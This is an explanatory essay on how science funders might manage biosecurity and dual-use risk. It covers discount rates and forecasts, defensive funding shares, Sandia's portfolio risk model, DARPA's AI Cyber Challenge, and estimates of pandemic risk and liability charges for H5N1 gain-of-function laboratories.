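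A later trial was more reassuring. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 153 novices attempted basic laboratory tasks over eight weeks. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed all three main tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12% respectively. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, which fits Clancy's view of the two groups. After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

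The trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Both surveys also asked about disasters far smaller than the one in the 2022 tournament, which would kill 1% of humanity, or 80 million people. Their figures therefore cannot simply replace the ones in Clancy's model. But they show how quickly informed opinion can change, and a funder would be unwise to rely entirely on one year's forecasts.

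### The objection to the discount rate

A discount rate gives less weight to effects further in the future. Clancy uses 2% a year, so people living a century from now count about 13% as much as people alive today, and people living 500 years from now count less than 0.005% as much.

He doesn't think future people matter less. The 2% is his estimate of the yearly chance that the world changes so much that nobody can predict the effects of today's policies. Transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points, and a major break in economic growth and extinction from other causes make up the rest. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he explained that this rate implies an upheaval about every 50 years on average.

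Critics reply that this reasoning fails for extinction, one of the few events whose distant effects are easy to predict. Nobody knows whether a reform of peer review will matter in 10,000 years, but if humanity dies out this century, there will almost certainly be no people then. Critics also doubt that uncertainty keeps growing at a constant rate, since the world in a million years is hardly more predictable than the world ten years after that. They would prefer a discount rate that starts at perhaps 1% and falls towards zero.

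The objection is sound, but it applies to only part of the model. Clancy applies the 2% rate to the benefits of science and to ordinary deaths, but not to the future that extinction would destroy. He leaves readers to decide what that future is worth. A lower rate would also raise the value of science, since most of its benefits arrive after 74 years, when the 2% rate has cut them by more than three-quarters.

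The criticism matters more when readers compare their own view of the future with Clancy's thresholds. He calculates that someone who trusts the superforecasters would oppose faster science only if they discounted the future by less than about 0.05% a year, which he considers extremely low. For someone who trusts the experts' forecast, any rate below 1.4% would be enough. The 2023 edition of the US government's guidance on cost-benefit analysis recommended 1.1% for the longest-run effects, which is low enough to count against faster science under the experts' forecast. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 edition, whose rates of 3% and 7% are too high to do so.

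He also concedes that without any discounting, a one-in-a-trillion chance that humans settle the galaxy would be worth at least a million years of present welfare. That is more than any threshold in the table. Someone who accepts this reasoning should oppose faster science even if the superforecasters are right.

A funder therefore cannot use the model to judge whether faster science is good without taking a view on the value of the very distant future. People have long disagreed about that value, but a funder still has to decide what to do with this year's budget.

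### Pursuing both aims at once

Clancy puts the chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction at about 6%. He gives the experts a one-in-four chance of being right. If they are, he sees an even chance that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, so slowing down would not help. Separately, he sees an even chance that faster science would shorten the dangerous period by bringing defences sooner. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.5 and 0.5 gives 6.25%.

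A 6% chance of a terrible outcome could still outweigh a 94% chance of a good one. Clancy doesn't try to calculate whether it does, because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond historical experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate aims, with more weight on the first, and paying little attention to how they interact. Economists often give similar advice about climate change, where a government can cut taxes to encourage growth and also subsidise renewable energy, without having to choose one policy that serves both purposes.

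He makes an exception for fields where the danger is unusually obvious, such as gain-of-function research. So his argument for managing risk across a portfolio is compatible with reviewing some projects individually.

Clancy also draws on a model by the economist Charles Jones in which growth is not dangerous in itself. In the model, a society moves more of its research budget to safety as it gets richer, because a longer life is worth more to people who already have plenty to spend. This supports setting aside part of a science budget for safety and suggests that the right share may rise over time, which is a reason to review a fixed quota every few years.

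### A fifth of one portfolio

Coefficient Giving could have responded to these doubts by leaving the field. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that one possibility was to give the money to unrelated causes such as farm animal welfare. Another was to care less about the speed of science and more about helping scientists choose wisely what to study.

Leaving would have meant giving up large benefits. Clancy said on the podcast that the world spends about $360 billion a year on science. If spending $1 billion a year on better scientific institutions made all this research 10% more effective, the gain would be like having another $36 billion of research. At his estimate of $70 in social value for each dollar, that would be worth about $2.5 trillion a year. He made up the 10% figure, but even a much smaller improvement would make this an excellent use of money.

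The funder chose to stay and set its target of about 20% for metascience, the study of how to fund and conduct science better. Berger and Oehlsen describe the projects that count towards the target as "directionally positive (though not optimized)" for biosecurity, meaning that they should help but are not necessarily the best biosecurity projects the money could buy. Berger and Oehlsen believe this share is enough to make the portfolio as a whole good for biosecurity.

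This compromise lets Clancy and the biosecurity team make grants without first agreeing about the forecasts. It also requires someone to look for protective projects, whereas screeners can only assess the proposals they receive.

It is less obvious why the metascience team needs its own target when Coefficient Giving already has a biosecurity programme. One possible reason is that the biosecurity team would have made its grants anyway, so those grants don't offset the extra risk from metascience. A target for the metascience portfolio makes the people who add the risk responsible for reducing it.

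### How large a share is enough

Berger and Oehlsen give no calculation behind the 20%. A simple illustrative calculation, which is not the funder's own method, shows what assumptions the figure depends on.

Suppose a funder spends a share *s* of its money on defensive work and the rest on ordinary science. Each ordinary dollar adds one unit of risk, and each defensive dollar removes *r* units. For every dollar in the portfolio, ordinary science adds 1 − *s* units and defensive work removes *rs*. The portfolio as a whole adds no risk if *rs* is at least 1 − *s*, or

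*r* ≥ (1 − *s*)/*s*.

If defensive work receives 20% of funding, there are four ordinary dollars for every defensive one, so each defensive dollar must remove at least four times the risk that an ordinary dollar adds in order to offset it. The minimum is twice as much at a one-third share and 19 times as much at 5%.

The formula helps explain how people with very different forecasts can accept the same share. Suppose the biosecurity team is right and the danger is ten times greater than the superforecasters think. Bringing the danger forward by a year does ten times as much harm, but a project that cuts it by a thousandth also does ten times as much good. The ratio *r* and the share the funder needs therefore stay the same. The forecasts still matter for deciding whether the risk is worth offsetting.

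A factor of four may be easy to reach when offsetting ordinary science, but it is harder with metascience. An ordinary science grant affects dangerous biology only slightly, while a biosecurity grant is aimed directly at it. In Clancy's invented example, however, each dollar spent on metascience has the effect of 36 dollars of research, and it would speed up dangerous discoveries to the same extent. Buying protective equipment for one laboratory would not make up for that, so the defensive share would have to pay for projects with similarly wide effects, such as changing how a government prepares for pandemics.

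Additionality, the extent to which a grant causes work that would not have happened without it, also matters. If half of the defensive money pays for projects that another funder would have supported, the other half has to remove twice as much risk per dollar. At a 20% share, the required factor rises from four to eight.

The formula also assumes that the last defensive dollar does as much good as the first. This may not matter for a small funder in a neglected field, but one that sets aside a large share for defensive work might run out of good projects before it spends the money.

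A biosecurity target covers only one kind of danger, but better science speeds up many fields. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. A target for AI would probably have to cover companies' computing power as well as grants. A metascience funder may also need to consider whether its work helps those companies.

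Breaking even on risk is a stricter test than doing more good than harm. If the superforecasters are right, faster science is worthwhile even with no defensive share, unless the distant future is extremely valuable. A funder that requires its portfolio to add no net risk is guarding against being wrong. A 20% defensive share sacrifices little, because the money still pays for useful work. This assumes that the funder spends the share it promised, which outsiders may find hard to check.

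### A ceiling on total risk

A minimum share for defensive work does not limit the danger in the rest of the portfolio. Where experts can score each project's risk, a funder could instead try to limit the combined risk.

*Risk Evaluation for Identification and Intervention in Dual Use Research of Concern* (Jones, DeMenno and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for doing this, developed at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The funder enters each project's cost, expected benefits and risks, along with the safeguards it could buy. A computer then searches for combinations of projects and safeguards that keep total risk low and total benefit high without exceeding the budget. The funder has to choose from the resulting list of efficient portfolios, in which it cannot improve one measure without making another worse.

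Each safeguard removes a proportion of the risk left by the others. If a project starts with risk *S* and its safeguards have combined strength *m*, the remaining risk is *S* × *e*^(−*m*). A safeguard added to others therefore removes less risk than it would alone.

Jones and colleagues tested the model on six hypothetical projects with a budget of $7 million. The projects involve two kinds of bird flu, H5N1 and H7N9, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections. Work on each virus could go to an advanced laboratory in an industrialised country or a cheaper, more typical one in a developing country. Experts scored the benefits from one to three. The risk below is the risk of a release into the environment if the funder pays for no new safeguards.

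| Project | Cost | Release risk | Benefit for diagnostic tests | Benefit for treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1, advanced laboratory | $2.0m | 5.7 | 3 | 3 |
| H5N1, typical laboratory | $0.75m | 6.9 | 3 | 3 |
| H7N9, advanced laboratory | $1.5m | 3.0 | 2 | 2 |
| H7N9, typical laboratory | $0.6m | 3.7 | 2 | 2 |
| RSV, advanced laboratory | $1.0m | 1.9 | 1 | 2 |
| RSV, typical laboratory | $0.5m | 2.3 | 1 | 2 |

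The funder could afford all six projects, which have a total risk of 23.5 and a diagnostic benefit of 12. Suppose it first sets a limit of 6 on the risk of any one project. It then has to drop the H5N1 project at the typical laboratory but can keep the other five. Total risk falls to 16.6 and the diagnostic benefit falls to 9.

Suppose it replaces this limit with a ceiling of 12.5 on total risk, an illustrative number that does not come from Sandia. The greatest diagnostic benefit it can get is 7, from both H7N9 projects and the H5N1 project at the advanced laboratory, with a total risk of 12.4. It has to reject both RSV projects, although they are the two safest on the list, because adding either one would push the total above the ceiling.

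This decision would seem odd to a reviewer looking at RSV alone, but the ceiling is meant to limit total risk across the portfolio, which separate reviews miss. A funder with a limit of 6 per project could approve a hundred projects with a risk of 5 each and never notice that the total had reached 500. With a ceiling, each new project must be worth its share of a limited amount of risk.

The choice also depends heavily on which benefits the funder counts. If it wants treatments instead of diagnostic tests, its best portfolio under the same ceiling is both H7N9 projects and both RSV projects, with a benefit of 8, a risk of only 10.9 and no H5N1 research. If it adds the two kinds of benefit with equal weight, as the Sandia experts did, the two portfolios tie at 14, and a sensible funder would pick the one with less risk. So whether the portfolio includes the most dangerous virus on the list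 could depend on a disagreement about the value of diagnostic tests.

Safeguards may change the answer again. Filtering the air that leaves the typical laboratory would cost $5,000. If the filter had the average effect that Jones and colleagues report, it would cut the release risk of the H5N1 project there from 6.9 to about 4.3. The project would then fall below the limit of 6 and be safer on this measure than the same work at the advanced laboratory. The filter would also protect the other two projects in the building, a benefit that the model includes but someone reviewing a single grant might overlook.

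Sandia's model searches for portfolios with low total risk and also sets a maximum acceptable risk for any one project, so a funder doesn't have to choose between the two limits. With only a ceiling on total risk, a funder could use nearly all of its allowed risk on one very dangerous experiment if that experiment promised enough benefit.

The results can be no better than the experts' scores. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that there have been too few dual-use research incidents to check the model properly, and they had not yet added uncertainty to it. A funder might reject a project because the portfolio scored 12.6 instead of 12.4, even though the experts could not reliably tell a 5 from a 6. The model also needs a risk score for every project, so it can limit only the dangers that someone has already recognised in a proposal, and the study of peer reviewers, for example, would score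 zero.

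## The case for funding defensive work

A funder can also start by asking what would protect people from a particular danger. It might pay for a better respirator, or for software that repairs other software, without first working out how much risk its other grants create. Supporters of this approach think it is often easier to speed up protection than to delay a dangerous technology.

### Why the order of inventions matters

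In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, because many countries could develop it and some would ignore a ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere after one release. But governments and other funders can affect how fast each technology develops, and therefore which comes first. Bostrom proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology, he wanted more research on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and the longest possible delay in the development of biological weapons.

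Suppose a dangerous technology is due in 20 years and the defence against it in 24. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% in each of the four years between, the total is about 4%. Bringing the defence forward by one year cuts it to about 3%. Delaying the danger by a year would do the same, but it would also delay any benefits of the technology. Making all of science 10% faster helps much less, because the gap shrinks by only about four months and begins almost two years sooner.

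The example assumes that people start using the defence as soon as it exists. A vaccine design in a journal protects nobody until someone makes and distributes the vaccine, so a funder may have to pay for much more than research.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues tried to make Bostrom's idea useful to policymakers. They distinguish defensive technologies from safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous, and from substitutes, which do the same job with less risk. Their main example of a success is low-emission energy. Governments could reduce the harm from burning coal by helping cleaner sources catch up, even without having foreseen climate change before coal came into use.

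The strategy requires someone to predict what a technology will do and to have enough influence to change its timing. Sandbrink and his co-authors conclude only that both are sometimes possible. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), mentions halting dangerous technologies as well as delaying them. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research, so a funder that already favoured the idea helped support its academic development.

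Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a wider audience in a November 2023 essay. He called his version "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to protect physical infrastructure and defend people against disease, hackers and deception, preferably in ways that don't require them to rely on a powerful authority. He thinks this would also protect freedom. If a vaccine arrives quickly, for instance, a government has less reason to punish people for spreading a disease.

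Buterin is warier of military research than Bostrom. Bostrom thought that work helping attackers and defenders equally was neutral for security, but an advantage if a responsible country did it. Buterin objects that this advantage depends on the leading power staying responsible. Their disagreement matters for DARPA, because its defensive programmes belong to a military department that also funds weapons.

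Buterin does not expect defence to be enough for AI. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025), he also proposed legal liability for AI developers and users, and a "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%.

### Why markets pay too little for protection

Bostrom describes reducing existential risk as a global public good, so both countries and companies have a reason to let others pay for it. Berger and Oehlsen see a similar problem with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, because no company or country gained by giving them up alone.

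Companies pay for safety when their customers want it. Self-driving cars would not sell if they crashed often, so carmakers have a commercial reason to prevent crashes. The market for vaccines works less well. Berger and Oehlsen think investors put too little into mRNA vaccines before covid-19, even relative to the benefits to rich countries, and ignored the benefits to people too poor to pay.

Free software has a similar problem. Hospitals, banks and power companies depend on programs that volunteers write and maintain, and a volunteer earns nothing extra for finding a flaw before a hacker does. Andrew Carney, who managed DARPA's competition to repair such programs, said in the podcast episode *DARPA's AIxCC* (2025) that this dependence was one reason for holding it.

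Buterin blames the profit motive for pushing technology in the wrong directions, but Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin does not explain how markets would have to change. A funder can pay for defensive work directly without answering that question, though only within its budget.

### A direction without a ratio

A quota sets the share of a funder's money that must go to lowering risk. With a defensive programme, the funder instead picks a problem, such as flaws in hospital software, and budgets whatever it thinks the problem deserves, whether that is 2% of its spending or all of it. Nobody has to classify the other grants or estimate the danger they add, and other programme managers can carry on as before.

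Private investors can work this way too. 80,000 Hours describes a defensive acceleration programme at Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start companies. The firm pays participants' living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for co-founders and ideas. In return, it gets an option to invest $250,000 in the resulting company, and then spends another 12 weeks helping the founders prepare to raise money. The terms direct money towards defensive work without setting a ratio between defensive and other work. They require a company that can attract investors, so they probably suit computer security better than protection for people who cannot pay.

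This freedom makes defensive programmes easy to start, but it also means that their success guarantees little about the funder's overall effect on risk. An agency could spend $30 million on defence and $3 billion on research that brings new dangers closer, and still meet all of its defensive programme's goals. The approach also depends on whether money can draw capable scientists to neglected problems, which is a separate question of fact.

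### A competition to repair software

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with the health agency ARPA-H. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair security flaws in widely used free software without human help. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million, and teams had to agree to release their systems publicly before they could accept prizes or compete in the final.

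Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the design in detail in *SoK*. Many of them worked on the winning system or for the competition's organisers, so they had unusually good access but were not neutral. The organisers cut 42 teams to seven in 2024. In the final, each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for AI language models, and its system ran by itself for about 143 hours. The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real programs, and wrote most of them specially so that an AI model could not reproduce the answer from its training.

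A system earned up to two points for proving a flaw existed and up to six for repairing it. Both scores fell by half as the deadline approached. Repairs earned more because they save a program's maintainers more work.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results. The percentages below are shares of all planted flaws.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
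|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The two rounds used different flaws and rules, so the table is only a rough measure of progress. The teams also repaired 11 of the real flaws, which nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 repairs.

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a successful task as a proof, a repair, a correct judgement on a security alert, or a set of linked findings, so one flaw could produce several successes for each of several teams. Together the teams spent about $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 different flaws, planted or real, that at least one team repaired. A single good system would cost less, because the seven teams duplicated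 one another's work. Neither average includes the prizes or two years of engineering.

Some of the repairs were also wrong. A system can stop a program from crashing without correcting the underlying mistake, or can break something that the automatic tests don't check. About 16% of the winning team's repairs failed, and only 32% of the third-placed team's were correct. The penalty for errors was fairly small, since a system that was wrong half the time lost only 6% of its points for that program. Volunteers who had to check every repair by hand would probably tolerate fewer errors.

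The final was also easier than the results suggest. When Zhang and colleagues tried a standard automated testing method on the planted flaws, it found 34 of the 63, and a simple AI agent repaired 31. Reliability mattered as much as ingenuity, because several teams' systems stopped working partway through. But the competition still produced something new, since six of the seven systems each found seven to 16 flaws that the standard method missed.

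All seven teams released their systems, and one made a version that runs on a laptop. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that got their tools into important software, in payments of $10,000, up to $200,000 per team. Even so, more than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that people outside the original teams could hardly use any of the seven. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines on a cloud service that the organisers had shut down. Chin and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, adapted it to run elsewhere and found ten previously unknown flaws in eight programs, three of them serious.

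The extra money for adoption was less than 5% of the prize fund. DARPA might have protected more software by paying for fewer record-breaking systems and more help for the volunteers who were supposed to use them. It is also hard to know how much sooner the competition got these tools to defenders. Zhang and colleagues note that by early 2026, general-purpose AI models had become very good at finding and repairing flaws, mostly thanks to commercial investment.

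### Protection against biological threats

DARPA has also paid for defences in biology. In 2017 it announced $65 million over four years for Safe Genes, a programme meant to make gene editing easier to control and reverse. Seven teams looked for ways to switch editing off, protect organisms from unwanted changes and remove engineered genes from the environment. Researchers in the programme found substances that block the most widely used editing enzyme. Gene drives spread a genetic change through a wild population, and some teams also tried to develop ones that people could limit or undo. A defensive programme may therefore have to study the technology it guards against.

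Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team has favoured defences that less often carry dual-use risk. It has supported the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which searches wastewater for the genetic material of unfamiliar pathogens, and Blueprint Biosecurity, a charity that works on disinfecting indoor air with ultraviolet light and on better protective equipment. Respirators would be of little help to someone trying to start a pandemic. A respirator that filters out one virus will also usually filter out another, so nobody has to predict which pathogen will cause the next pandemic.

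The results of defensive biosecurity work are harder to measure than those of a software competition. DARPA could plant 63 flaws and count how many the teams found. A biosecurity funder can measure how soon a system detects an ordinary flu season, or how much a respirator costs, but it cannot stage a pandemic to see how many lives either would save.

Berger and Oehlsen also mention a grant to the biochemist David Baker, who uses AI to design proteins for vaccines and snakebite treatments. This work is less clearly defensive than a respirator, because better tools for designing helpful proteins might also help someone design harmful ones.

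### When the defence also helps attackers

The AI Cyber Challenge shows the same difficulty more plainly. To prove a flaw existed, a system had to produce an input that made the program misbehave, and an attacker could use that input as a starting point. DARPA then required the teams to release their systems to everyone. Critics can reasonably ask whether the agency paid for protection or for a better way to break into computers. By Bostrom's test, a technology that helps attackers and defenders equally does not improve security.

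Attackers also have some natural advantages. They need only one flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them, and finding a flaw is often easier than repairing it. Even in a competition that paid extra for repairs, the teams found 18 real flaws but left seven unrepaired. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), three prominent security experts warned that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Chin and colleagues report that the volunteers behind curl, a program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after a flood of unconfirmed AI-written reports.

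Supporters of such programmes reply that the balance depends on how a funder designs them. DARPA's scoring pushed the teams towards tools that complete a repair, which an attacker doesn't need. A funder could go further and refuse to fund tools that only find flaws.

Defenders can also use a tool before attackers do. Two-thirds of the scored challenges in the final concerned recent changes to a program, much like those developers check before they release a new version. If developers catch a flaw at that point, it never reaches the public. The organisers privately told maintainers about flaws in software already in use, which gave them time to prepare a repair. This advantage is smaller when users are slow to install updates, because a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was.

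A funder or company can also limit who gets the tool. OpenAI put stricter safeguards against misuse on a model it released for finding and repairing flaws (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). DARPA chose open release instead, because many of the people it wanted to help were volunteers with little money. Limits on access protect the public only while attackers have nothing similar. Cheaper models were catching up by August 2026, according to *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026).

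This weakens the case for restricting access and strengthens the one for paying for repairs. If attackers can already find flaws with an ordinary commercial model, withholding a tool that also repairs them mainly hurts the volunteers. Even with the tool, volunteers would need time and money to check each repair, and a funder could provide that without giving attackers anything.

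## The case for charging each project for its risk

Laboratories whose work increases the need for defences pay nothing extra when a funder pays for those defences. Farquhar and colleagues would charge the laboratories for this risk by adding each project's expected harm to its cost.

A price can rise in proportion to the damage, but Cotton-Barratt, one of the proposal's three authors, doubts that a researcher's guilt can. In 80,000 Hours' summary of his argument, a researcher whose accident killed five people would feel terrible, but one whose accident killed 500 million could not feel 100 million times worse.

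Farquhar and colleagues use the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus to illustrate how hard it is to forecast benefits. Critics complained at the time that the scientists promised only vague future benefits, but the scientists later argued that their work had helped with the response to the 2009 flu pandemic.

### The dispute over H5N1

H5N1 bird flu has killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, announced that his laboratory had produced a version that could spread between mammals. Supporters hoped such work would help scientists prepare for pandemics. After the US government paused funding for it in 2014, supporters and critics tried to quantify the danger.

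In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) made the kind of calculation needed to price a project's risk. US laboratories handling dangerous pathogens at the second-highest safety level had recorded four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Estimates of the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled spread ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% per year that a given laboratory will cause a pandemic.

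Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a pandemic would infect 24–38% of the world's population and kill 1–60% of those infected. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* gives the resulting range as 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths. Multiplying the deaths by the chance of a pandemic gives an expected toll of about 2,000 to 1.6 million people for each year that one laboratory does this work. Lipsitch and Inglesby offered their figures as an illustration and invited others to correct them.

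Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that an average laboratory was a poor guide to his own. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he started with a rate below one infection per 70,000 worker-years. He divided that rate by ten for his laboratory's equipment, training and rules, and reduced it further for vaccination and prompt antiviral treatment. For ten workers, he expected less than one infection every million years.

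He then assumed that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker 100 times less infectious, and that quarantine would cut the chance of spread by another factor of 100. He halved the result because the virus had adapted to ferrets rather than people. On these assumptions, a worker would catch the virus and pass it on less than once every 33 billion years.

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called Fouchier's factors of ten and 100 arbitrary. They thought vaccines and drugs would make a worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, and only if someone noticed the infection in time. Many workers in the accident records already had such protection, so Fouchier had partly counted its effect twice. Even a record of no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%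 a year, not far below the original 0.2%.

They also described three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff took dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, wrongly believing it was safe. This is probably the most damaging criticism, because Fouchier multiplied the effects of his safeguards together as if each would fail separately, and a single mistake of this kind defeats most of them at once.

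If a virus that spreads between ferrets is unlikely to spread between people, the experiment is safer, but its results are also less useful to health officials deciding which natural viruses to fear. Lipsitch and Inglesby consider a hypothetical case in which only a quarter of such strains are dangerous to people. The risk is then a quarter of what it would be if all of them were, but officials who rely on the results would focus on the wrong virus three times out of four. Fouchier still considers ferrets useful for learning how flu spreads through the air, provided that scientists check the results before applying them to people.

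### What Gryphon could and could not measure

NIH paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for an independent study of the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Casagrande (2016) summarised his team's findings in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. The team mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones. It found that a flu virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of those infected would be more dangerous than any natural strain yet identified. For bird flu, greater transmissibility was the only change that increased the risk of an accidental pandemic.

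The team described the benefits only in words. They judged, for example, that some of the coronavirus work was critical for developing and approving new treatments. A funder therefore could not subtract the benefits from the risks, and Farquhar and colleagues designed their proposal partly to avoid this problem.

But setting a charge also requires an absolute estimate of risk, and Gryphon's were weak. The team expected one accidental infection from US influenza and coronavirus laboratories every three to 8.5 years, with about a one-in-250 chance that it would lead to a pandemic, which implies an accidental pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years. Casagrande told Undark that his team had included absolute estimates because they had to, and had explained in the report why they were "a bad idea". He had more confidence in the comparisons, which a funder can use to decide which of two experiments to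 charge more for, but not how much to charge for either.

Farquhar and colleagues answer that a rough published number is better than a reviewer's unstated one, because other people can challenge it. They can do so only if they can follow the calculation. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk analyst who advised on the review, called Gryphon's work conscientious but "essentially unauditable".

### What one laboratory would pay

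Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, used figures from Gryphon's draft to estimate the risk of a pandemic from one laboratory working on transmissible bird flu. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years, but supposed that three might have gone unnoticed, a rate of 0.15% per laboratory-year. Klotz assumed 3% of that rate for a more secure laboratory and multiplied it by a 0.4% chance that an infection would cause a pandemic, which gives a risk of about one in 5.6 million a year.

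Klotz assumes that a pandemic would kill about 90 million people, so the expected toll is 16 deaths a year. He remarks that no ethics committee would approve a medical study expected to kill that many people. He suspects the true figure is 50 times higher.

The table applies his figure of 90 million deaths to each estimate, so only the probability changes. Governments convert deaths into money with a "value of a statistical life", based on what society will pay to reduce small risks of death. The value here is $1 million per life, chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

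| Source of the probability | Yearly chance of a pandemic | Expected deaths a year | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 | $90 billion |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | $9 billion |
| Klotz | 1 in 5.6 million | 16 | $16 million |
| Fouchier | below 1 in 33 billion | below 0.003 | below $3,000 |

Fouchier's figure is the chance that a worker infects anyone else, so his estimate of the chance of a pandemic would be even lower. The charge is trivial on his numbers but more than any research funder could pay on Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

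A funder may not need to settle the whole dispute. If reviewers think a year of the work is worth at most $1 million more than its direct cost, they should refuse it when the chance of a pandemic is above one in 90 million. Three of the four estimates are far above that.

Averaging the experts' estimates would not help the laboratory much either. If an assessor were 99% sure Fouchier was right and gave Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure a 1% chance, the charge would still be about $90 million. The average depends almost entirely on the most pessimistic estimate the assessor takes seriously. For pandemic research, then, a price might work much like a ban, and the real decision would be whose estimates to count.

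### Compulsory insurance

The insurance version would make laboratories liable for accidents even if nobody could prove negligence. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) explains that liability alone would not be enough, because many universities cover their own accidents and none could pay for a pandemic. A university that would be bankrupted by a $10 billion accident has little financial reason to care whether the accident costs $10 trillion instead.

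An insurer loses money if it sets the premium too low, so it has a reason to estimate the risk carefully. If the insurer gave discounts for safer equipment, laboratories would save money by installing it, and engineers would have a market for better designs.

The closest precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made operators of private US nuclear plants liable for accidents and required them to buy as much insurance as the market offered. Before the Act, insurers had been unwilling to cover nuclear plants for three reasons that also apply to dangerous biology: the possible losses were too large, the risks were hard to model and there were few customers.

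By 2017 the Act also required nuclear companies to cover more than $10 billion jointly, beyond their individual policies. They did not have to set this money aside in advance, so a disaster could leave the whole industry struggling to pay. Farquhar and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds as a safer source of money. Investors in these bonds earn interest in ordinary years and lose their capital if the disaster happens, so the money is available from the start.

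No insurer could cover hundreds of millions of deaths, so the law would probably have to cap the liability. Farquhar and colleagues think a high enough cap would still make laboratories more careful, but such a cap could remove most of the charge. With Klotz's probability and a cap of $10 billion, the expected payout falls from $16 million a year to about $1,800, which a laboratory could easily afford and reviewers would barely notice. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a capped system would still need regulators for the most extreme risks. Insurance seems better suited to accidents like the one at Pirbright, which was very expensive but within what insurers could pay.

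### A charge set by a public body

A public charge doesn't require a cap, because the laboratory pays only the expected damage, in advance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would give the money to the agencies that would respond to a disaster, such as public health agencies. They leave open whether one country should keep it all, since a pandemic would harm people everywhere.

Unlike an insurer, a public assessor loses nothing by setting the wrong charge. Scientists would press for a low charge and opponents of the research for a high one, and when risk estimates are as far apart as those for H5N1, an assessor could defend almost any charge. Detailed assessments are also expensive (Gryphon's contract alone cost more than many grants), which is a good reason to set one charge for each broad category of work.

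Paying the charges out of existing research budgets would leave less money for science, so Farquhar and colleagues suggest that governments increase those budgets. Governments already bear the cost of outbreaks, so the increase would make an existing subsidy visible. It would have to be general, because refunding each project's charge would remove the reason to choose safer work.

### A budget for risk

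Charging each project for its risk means an important project can justify more risk than a trivial one, whereas hard rules about which experiments are too dangerous apply regardless of an experiment's value. In a related argument about H5N1 research, Lipsitch and Inglesby say funders should compare the work with what the same money could achieve elsewhere, for example in vaccines, surveillance or safer virology.

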